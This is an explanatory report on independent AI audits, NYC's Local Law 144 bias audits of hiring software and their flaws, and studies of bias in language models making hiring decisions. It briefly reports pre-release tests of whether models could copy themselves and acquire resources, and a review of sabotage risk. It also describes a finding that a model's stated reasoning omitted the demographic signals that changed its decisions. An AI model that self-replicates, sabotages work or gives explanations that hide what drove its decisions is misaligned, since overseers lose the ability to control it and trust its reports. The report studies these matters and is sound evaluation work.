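# Independent published audits of general-purpose AI models and who can fund them

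## What is an independent audit of an AI model?

In an independent audit of an AI model, an outside examiner checks the model against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. The examiner must be free of pressures, especially from the company that trained the model, that could change what the examiner looks for or reports. Accountants and workplace inspectors have long done comparable work. AI auditing is new and much of it is voluntary, though New York City and Illinois have each passed an audit law.

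How hard an audit is depends heavily on what the system does. A tool that ranks résumés makes one kind of decision, so its auditor knows what to measure. The auditor can collect the applications the tool scored and compare the share of men and the share of women it advanced. Suppose it advanced 40% of the men and 30% of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.75. US tests for employment discrimination generally flag ratios below 0.8, as Bogen (2025) notes in *Assessing AI*, though people may dispute that threshold.

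An auditor checking a chatbot model that also writes code and gives medical advice has no single decision to count. Sound medical answers are not evidence that the code is secure, and other companies may build the model into products that nobody considered during testing. The auditor therefore has to choose what to test, and it matters a great deal who makes that choice.

The résumé ranker is a narrow tool, an AI system for one kind of decision. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and is built into many products. The company that trains a model is its developer, and a company that puts it to use is a deployer.

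### What each kind of check can conclude

Bogen, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, found people using "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still uses an umbrella term, "third-party assessment", for all of them. Distinguishing the terms matters because the checks they refer to support very different conclusions.

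An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what a model can do or tends to do. The result is valid for one version of the model under particular conditions. *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes three approaches. Evaluators can score the model on a fixed set of questions, try to draw out a specific harmful behaviour, or explore without knowing in advance what they are looking for.

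An audit may use evaluations as evidence, but it adds a standard and a judgement. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and weighing evidence about an entity and reporting the result to those with a stake in it. For example, the share of medical questions a model answers correctly, say 85%, is an evaluation result. It can become an audit finding only if someone has specified what rate is good enough for a particular use. Bogen advises evaluators to set that threshold before they run the test, because they could fit a later threshold to the score.

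Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail. One success proves that the failure is possible, but a run of unsuccessful attempts proves much less, since a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded. For instance, before GPT-4 and Claude were released in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested how far they could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Thornton and colleagues treat a negative result in such a test as some evidence of safety, but not a guarantee. Bogen recommends a broad group of testers who can probe the model however they like to discover harms that nobody foresaw. Specialists with a defined protocol are likely to do better at testing whether a particular safeguard holds.

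A compliance audit establishes whether a company followed a law or its own published rules. A company can comply fully with weak rules, so passing the audit does not mean that its model is safe. Mökander and colleagues contrast this with a risk audit, an open-ended investigation of how a system might cause harm. They doubt that compliance audits alone can give adequate assurance about large language models. Their reasons in 2023 were that few standards existed and that rules written for one sector are a poor fit for a model that people adapt to many uses. New laws have since weakened the first reason, but the second still applies.

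Certification is a formal statement that a product or company meets a standard, and it typically rests on an external audit. A certificate records only a pass, not everything the auditor saw, so a buyer can learn no more from it than what the standard contains. An organic food label is informative because a US federal standard defines "organic". Raji, Xu and colleagues warn in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that certificates for corporate social responsibility, where the criteria are vague, can become a rubber stamp. A certificate that a chatbot is "responsible" would carry the same risk.

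All of these terms can cover either producing new facts or analysing evidence that already exists. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws this distinction in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, produces new facts when it measures dangerous capabilities. It analysed existing evidence when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Buck suspects that the two jobs need different skills and doubts that one organisation should always do both. Readers of a published review therefore need to know which evidence the reviewer produced and which came from the developer.

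### First, second and third parties

In a first-party examination, the developer checks its own model. At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves." Self-examination still has advantages, because insiders know the system best, can start long before release, and leave records that an outsider can later check.

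In a second-party examination, a customer checks its supplier or hires someone to do so. For example, a city might test face-recognition software before buying it. A third party is neither the developer nor its customer.

Raji and colleagues follow that convention, and they note that usage varies. Bogen reports that some people instead count any reviewer under contract to the audited company as a second party. A consultant whom a developer hires to examine its model is thus a third party under the first convention and a second party under the other. The first is more common, and under it "third party" means only that the examiner comes from outside the developer. Independence, meaning freedom from financial, personal and practical pressures on the findings, has to be established separately in each case. Some third parties are not there to pass judgement. According to the Frontier Model Forum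 (2025), the industry body of the large developers, outside assessors may simply supplement a developer's own staff with expertise or with extra help during busy periods of testing.

### The model, the product and the organisation

Mökander and colleagues distinguish three things an AI audit can examine. They designed this scheme for large language models because one company usually trains such a model and many others adapt it.

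A model audit examines the trained model before anyone builds it into a product. The auditor looks for properties that will carry over into later uses. Mökander and colleagues suggest at least four: performance across tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to attempts to extract private training data, and truthfulness. For truthfulness they point to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 subject areas, but add that a strong score does not imply that the model will be truthful in a specialised field. A model audit can therefore identify weaknesses for the companies that build on the model, but it cannot certify their products.

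An application audit examines one of those products, such as a medical advice service that runs on the chatbot model. The product has a definite purpose and group of users, and sector-specific law usually applies to it, so auditing it is more like checking the résumé ranker. Mökander and colleagues want these audits to continue after launch, because products and their effects change.

A governance audit examines the developer's organisation. The auditor reviews how the company manages risk, reconstructs a record of how it built the model, and maps who is responsible for what. This deserves separate treatment because the quality of the development process can differ from the quality of the resulting model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a rubric for grading both how people built a system and the quality of the outcomes.

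The three objects overlap. Training data, for example, matters both to the model's biases and to the company's working practices. Mökander and colleagues want the findings at each level to feed into the others. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for auditing the organisation in particular, because risk also comes from computing hardware, security and management decisions, and because a model can do harm inside the company without ever reaching the public. They call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". A headline that a company's AI "passed an audit" can lead readers to make this error if it doesn't name which object was audited.

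### What the auditor gets to see

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Deeper access can also let the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour), read the records of its training, or talk to the staff who built it.

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can easily miss a hidden flaw. An auditor who has the model's weights can search for weaknesses automatically, or train the model a little further to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and stresses that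 it shows how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum for an informative audit can fall short of what a rigorous one needs. The access needed also depends on what is being audited, since questioning a chatbot will not show whether managers overruled their safety staff. Casper and colleagues conclude that an audit report should state what access the auditor had, which seems hard to dispute.

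### Five powers over an audit

Mökander and colleagues left open who should conduct these audits. This matters because a developer can influence an audit without changing any test results if it chooses the auditor, pays for the audit, sets its scope, grants access or controls publication. Thornton and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI companies should not have exclusive control over whether an audit happens, or over the choice of auditor, scope, access or publication. Raji and colleagues add payment to this list.

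Whoever chooses the auditor can pick a lenient one. Whoever pays can suggest that more work will follow, which Bogen thinks could lead an auditor to soften its findings even if it has full editorial control. Whoever sets the scope can favour questions likely to have flattering answers, and whoever grants access can withhold unfavourable evidence. Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else learns the results.

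Two audits of hiring software divided control differently between the company and its outside auditor. HireVue, which sold automated assessments of video interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope and the public communication of the results, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics gave its auditors, a group of academic researchers, more control. It paid their university through a research grant before it saw any results. Its contract barred it from editing or suppressing the findings, except to protect proprietary information, and the researchers published the contract, the protocol and the budget. Raji and colleagues still consider the audit's independence compromised, because pymetrics had helped to frame the questions.

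A court can divide the powers differently. When Meta settled US government claims over discriminatory housing advertisements in 2022, it agreed to have an outside reviewer verify its compliance reports. According to Bogen, Meta could propose a reviewer, but the government could object and ask the court to select another. The settlement fixed the measures and listed the information Meta had to hand over. At the other extreme, a journalist who tests a public chatbot without asking permission can choose the questions and publish the answers, but can learn only what the public version reveals.

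All these examiners are third parties, so the label alone doesn't show who holds any of the five powers. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the audited company selects and pays the auditor, decides scope and access, and faces little follow-up. Brundage and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

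Publication matters because most people who depend on a general-purpose model cannot inspect it. An unpublished audit may help the company's engineers, but it doesn't help a hospital, an insurer or a legislator, who have no access to the weights or the internal test records. Some of that material should stay confidential for security reasons, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine it and publish conclusions that outsiders can use, with a full report for the company's board and a redacted one for the public.

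Publishing only favorable audits can be worse than publishing none. Suppose, for illustration, that an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one audit. A developer that commissions four audits with unrelated errors has a 59% chance of getting at least one pass. If it publishes only that one, the public will be misled even if every auditor worked honestly.

Readers often have to take even a published report on trust. Buck points out that its conclusion may rest on facts the report leaves out, so readers learn only that things look fine based on private evidence. They cannot check that evidence, but they can judge the conditions under which the auditor worked if the report discloses them. The pymetrics researchers, for example, published their contract and budget along with their findings, so critics could see the terms, and some objected to them.

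## What have mandated bias audits of hiring software shown?

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to make companies commission and publish audits of commercial AI tools. Its Local Law 144 has applied to hiring and promotion software since July 2023. The published audits leave open whether the tools discriminate, even though hiring tools should be easier to audit than other AI tools because auditors can count their decisions. Employers largely decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and auditors may use data that hide a problem.

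### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement.

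Whether an employer needs an audit depends largely on the phrase "substantially assist". In its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, limits the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each therefore needs an audit. If it cuts the score to 30% and raises one interview to 40%, it doesn't, although the same software may still cause many applications to be rejected. The department's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also exempts software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied for a job.

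Employers must get the audit, even though most lease their tools from a vendor. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A vendor may hire an auditor for its own tool and share the results with its customers, but the customers remain responsible for having a valid audit.

Under the rule, an independent auditor must be able to judge objectively and must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a material financial interest in either, at any point during the audit. The employer or vendor can choose the auditor and pay its fee, which in practice does not disqualify it. The department keeps no list of approved auditors.

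Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of its data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

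Local Law 144 requires the audit to compare people by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not require the audit to look at age or disability, or to test whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a large disparity may keep using the tool under this law, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

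### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Every such audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who moved forward) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the department's worked example, a résumé screener advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

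Some tools score candidates, and the employer sets the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample, and divides the rates in the same way.

The usual US benchmark of 0.8 is known as the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disproportionately excludes a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called this "merely a rule of thumb". An employer whose ratio is below 0.8 can expect scrutiny and must justify its procedure, while a higher ratio helps the employer but does not rule out every claim.

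Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no threshold. In another of the department's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio is 0.33 for Asian women and 0.47 for white men. The example shows employers how to present such numbers, and the law requires only that they publish them.

### How an acceptable ratio can hide a bad one

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but it can also make a disparity disappear, as in this invented example:

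| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.50 |
| Pooled | 280 of 800 (35%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.86 |

Employer A selects women at well under four-fifths of the rate for men. Employer B selects men at a lower rate than women. The city's formula divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so the ratio for men at B is 0.67. Pooling the two employers' data gives a ratio of 0.86, which looks acceptable because it is above four-fifths, and both employers can post it without falsifying anything. Half of the men in the pool applied to B, where few men were selected, and this lowers the pooled rate for men towards the rate for women.

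Small groups cause a different problem, because one decision can change the result substantially. In the department's résumé example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule partly addresses this by letting auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate. As a result, the analysis tends to leave out the smallest groups, often Indigenous applicants. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the impact ratios were missing for this reason.

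Applicants can also decline to state their sex or race, and the auditor then leaves them out of the calculation. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tested how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to a single group. They computed that group's ratio twice, once as if the tool had rejected all of these people and once as if it had selected them all. The department's résumé example leaves out 250 people. By the same method, if all of them were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, rather than the 0.84 calculated without them.

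Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that those bounds are extreme, since the applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they did, 70% of the ratios in the audits studied could be below 0.8. If they instead resembled the known applicants in sex and race, the figure would fall to 28%, which is still a large share. Sex or race information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several, these applicants outnumbered the rest.

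For scoring tools, comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can hide a disparity among the top scorers. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the rate for men. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores.

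A published ratio of 0.9 therefore means only that, among the people in the auditor's data whose group was known, the less selected group advanced, or scored above the median, at nine-tenths of the rate of the most favoured group. It is not evidence that the tool picks the right people, because a lottery would also score close to 1.00 in a large enough pool. To apply the figure to a particular employer, a reader would also need to know how much of the data came from that employer and where it sets its cut-off. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, and federal agencies have used it that way, but it may reflect a handful of decisions or a difference in qualifications that the employer can justify.

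### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers that had hired Cornell graduates or ran large internship programmes. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 employers had posted both.

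Some 95% of these employers had no posted audit, but that does not show that they broke the law. An employer without one may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have had an audit done and kept it private, which would be a violation. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot say how many do not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One company reported that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, which suggests that the law changed at least one employer's behaviour, though perhaps not as the council intended.

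Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withheld unfavorable audits, and there is some direct evidence for this. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to post it. They also thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the student search began, although it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

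Publishing an audit can also be a greater financial risk for an employer than not publishing one. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help whoever brings it. A cautious lawyer might well advise an employer to risk the fine.

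Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom were at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, which makes the results look much worse than those of the student search.

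Much of that gap may arise because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while this figure counts audits with any low ratio. A full audit reports 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, as the earlier sample implies, and the ratios were independent, about 40% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Neither study can establish what proportion of hiring tools in New York are biased, because both covered only what employers chose to post, and some of the low ratios must come from very small groups.

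The reports varied in quality. About 16% relied on "test data", which the rule allows when an employer has too little real data. One auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so that audit could not reveal anything about the tool. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not work out which job the tool was for. And 54% contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, so even this simple formula did not produce comparable numbers.

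Some auditors and vendors made claims that their figures did not support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded "passes" against its own standards, even where sex or race was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. The city has not set a standard for passing, though a reader who saw only the word "passed" would reasonably assume that it had.

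### What the auditors reported

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Groves and colleagues, helps explain why the reports vary so much. Between July and December 2023, the team interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of whom had conducted or supported these audits. The sample is small, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part, so the interviews can reveal problems with the audits but can't establish how common they are.

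Auditors often had trouble getting data. The employer needs the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law does not require the vendor to share them. Auditors said that non-disclosure agreements blocked access and that they had to press some vendors hard. Some clients shared little data until the first results pointed to a problem. One auditor said clients first reacted to such results by insisting that they must have supplied the wrong data.

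The same auditor pointed out that because the guidance has almost nothing on how to sample the data, an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The department requires the summary to explain any limit on the data, such as a particular region or period, but readers can't check whether the explanation is complete.

Interviewees also described auditors guessing applicants' race or sex from their names, although the department forbids it. In one case, a client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. The resulting "impact ratio" therefore could not measure how the tool treated women.

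The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor could also advise a client on fixing the tool. Some thought so, but others thought this was incompatible with independence and would not call themselves auditors when they did advisory work. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 has no such ban. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some employers had used another department of their own company, which they argued was independent enough. The rule excludes anyone who works for the employer, so those in-house audits look like clear violations.

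One auditor, however, argued that working closely with clients had improved the clients' record-keeping, which in turn made the audit better. Interviewees also reported that the law had prompted some companies to document their AI systems for the first time and to discuss responsible use. These changes mostly benefit the companies and do little to help an applicant who wants to know whether to trust a particular tool.

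The city also chose the loose definition of the tools deliberately. Groves and colleagues analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

### Has anyone enforced it?

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) and Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* give the same main findings from the report. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group,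 which sells these bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Both firms therefore gain if employers expect tougher enforcement.

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to test how it handled them. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software they don't know about, and the employers most likely to be breaking the law are those that never sent a notice.

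The Comptroller then rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the public posting. Nobody has tested these potential violations in a hearing. The 32 companies came from the lists compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, so all of them had published something, and the recheck could not detect companies that should have published an audit but did not.

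The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The steps it declined included researching why there were so few complaints and setting up a process to look for violations that nobody had complained about. Those two steps would have done the most to resolve the null-compliance problem, so its promises to improve complaint forms and train staff are less impressive than its acceptance of ten recommendations suggests.

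The department's leadership and resources changed in 2026. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. These give it more capacity to look for violations itself, though that may not lead to penalties. WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

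New York City's audit requirement has stayed much the same. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city government's own employees, but does not amend Local Law 144. A change in federal policy could matter more. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination. If federal agencies act on that view, a low ratio will carry less risk of a federal investigation, and employers will have less reason to care about the audit result even though the city's formula stays the same.

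### The voluntary audits of pymetrics and HireVue

Before the city required anything, two vendors of hiring software had arranged outside audits. One of them, Pymetrics, sold software that recommended candidates based on how they played a set of games. Christo Wilson and colleagues published their audit of it in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. They examined whether the software checked its models against the four-fifths rule before clients used them, as the company claimed. The audit covers more than a table of ratios would, because it examines the safeguard as well as the outcome, but it does not establish that a good score in the games predicts good work.

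Payment was the obvious objection. The advance grant and the ban on suppressing findings answer part of it, and they give more protection than Local Law 144 gives any auditor. They don't address the complaint by Raji and colleagues about who framed the questions. The published paper also had company staff among its authors, including the chief executive, Frida Polli. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that firms have an incentive to share data with researchers when they expect a favourable result, so a favourable audit of one volunteer is weak evidence about the companies that did not volunteer.

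HireVue gave its auditor, ORCAA, much less protection. A critic who signed the non-disclosure agreement could compare the company's public statements with the report, but would be restricted in explaining what was wrong with those statements.

Under Local Law 144, employers that use HireVue's tools have posted impact ratios that anyone can read without signing anything. But when Gerchick and colleagues compared the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, they found many identical figures and concluded that the reports probably drew on the same analyses. The law permits audits to use pooled data, which would explain the matches. A JetBlue applicant who looks up the software's ratio cannot tell how many of the people it covers applied to JetBlue.

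## How far does a bias result for one task carry over to a general-purpose model?

A bias result for one task is weak evidence about any other task, even when the same model performs both. The result describes how one version of a model, given one prompt, treated one population on one task, with one cut-off between success and failure. Researchers have changed several of these conditions and seen the measured bias grow, vanish or reverse.

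A hiring tool keeps most of the conditions fixed, whereas a general-purpose model keeps almost none:

| Condition | Résumé-ranking tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Scoring applicants | Whatever a user asks for |
| Population | People who apply to that employer | Anyone a user describes |
| Prompt | The vendor writes it once, if the tool needs one | Each deployer or user writes their own |
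| Threshold | The employer sets a cut-off | Often none, because the output may be advice or a story |
| Version | Changes when the vendor updates the tool | Several versions in use at once, with frequent replacements |

The contrast is a matter of degree. New York's pooled audits mixed applicants from several employers, and a vendor can build its hiring tool on a general-purpose model, so the developer's updates also change the tool. Still, an auditor can list the conditions that matter for a résumé ranker and test under them, whereas nobody can list in advance the prompts people will give a chatbot.

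### How a paired test works

A low impact ratio may reflect either bias or a difference in qualifications, and a paired test can separate the two. The tester copies an application, changes only the name or another signal of group membership, and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known case, a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which fictitious résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

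Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They showed it 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings and asked for a yes or no on each candidate. The model advanced only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. Both candidates got the same answer in the other 94% of pairs. Overall, the model advanced candidates with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names.

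A model can pass a paired test and still disadvantage a group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that deletes names before scoring. Changing the name cannot affect its scores, but it may still give people lower scores for details that correlate with their race or sex. When the team removed names, pronouns and similar clues from real applications, they could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

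Names also signal more than race, so *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models share out charitable aid, uses names that people had rated as sounding about equally competent and hard-working. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a control résumé with no name. Some models scored named résumés below the control and others scored them above it, which a comparison between groups alone would not show.

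### The early studies

The broadest early test came from a developer, Anthropic. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested their employer's model, Claude 2.0. They wrote 70 yes-or-no decisions, from approving a mortgage to going on a date, and described the person in each using every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gives 9,450 questions. A group scores zero if it fares the same as a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

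The scores were positive for women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and negative for people over 60. When only a name signalled race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal removed most of the differences.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) got the opposite result on race in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They used three embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, and they favoured White men over Black men every time. But the White names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text, in proportion to the US population.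 When the researchers matched the names for frequency, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Eight language models generally rated women and non-white candidates moderately higher. The team also calculated impact ratios for the real applicants from GPT-3.5's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than White applicants with a cut-off of 5, but White applicants did better with a cut-off of 4, and the groups were nearly equal with a cut-off of 3. These estimates are imprecise, but they illustrate how an employer could reverse the apparent direction of bias by changing the cut-off while using the same model.

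*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, a 2024 study, asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to choose among names for 40 occupations. White women's names were the most favoured group in 28 occupations for GPT-3.5 and 26 for Llama 3. Another study from the same year reported that GPT-3.5 favoured minority candidates instead.

### Newer models and more realistic prompts

Gao and colleagues tested 13 later models alongside GPT-3.5-turbo. None significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues read this as a reversal between generations, probably caused by changes in how developers train models to behave. A model's version clearly matters, but the evidence for a general reversal is thin, because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only 2023 model they tested. Tamkin and colleagues had already found a bias in the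 opposite direction in Claude 2.0, which also came out in 2023.

A model's measured bias can depend as much on the test setting as on the model's version. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with a simple hiring test that included an instruction not to discriminate. Four openly available models had racial gaps of about two points or less. The paper then added details a real employer might supply: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

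Asking for written reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic signal did, so an auditor who relied on the model's explanations would have missed the bias. Most of the "realistic" prompts still lacked a detailed job description, so a real employer's results could differ again.

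A larger test on newer models found no clear bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking them to rate, approve or rank people in hiring, lending and emergency triage. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

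This does not show that the models are fair. For hiring, the researchers had enough data to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the largest in *FairFund-Bench*, but for lending and triage they did not. They also used only 12 base profiles in each field, kept the prompts short, and mostly switched off the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias under bare prompts, so the two sets of results are compatible.

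### Why the studies disagree

Bias results depend partly on the format of the question. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests, one of them their own, on the same ten models. When a test forced a model to choose between two equal candidates, most models leaned towards women. On social class, they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. When another test asked the same models to invent a person with a given occupation, the results followed the usual gender stereotypes. One model can show both patterns, so its bias may not have a single direction.

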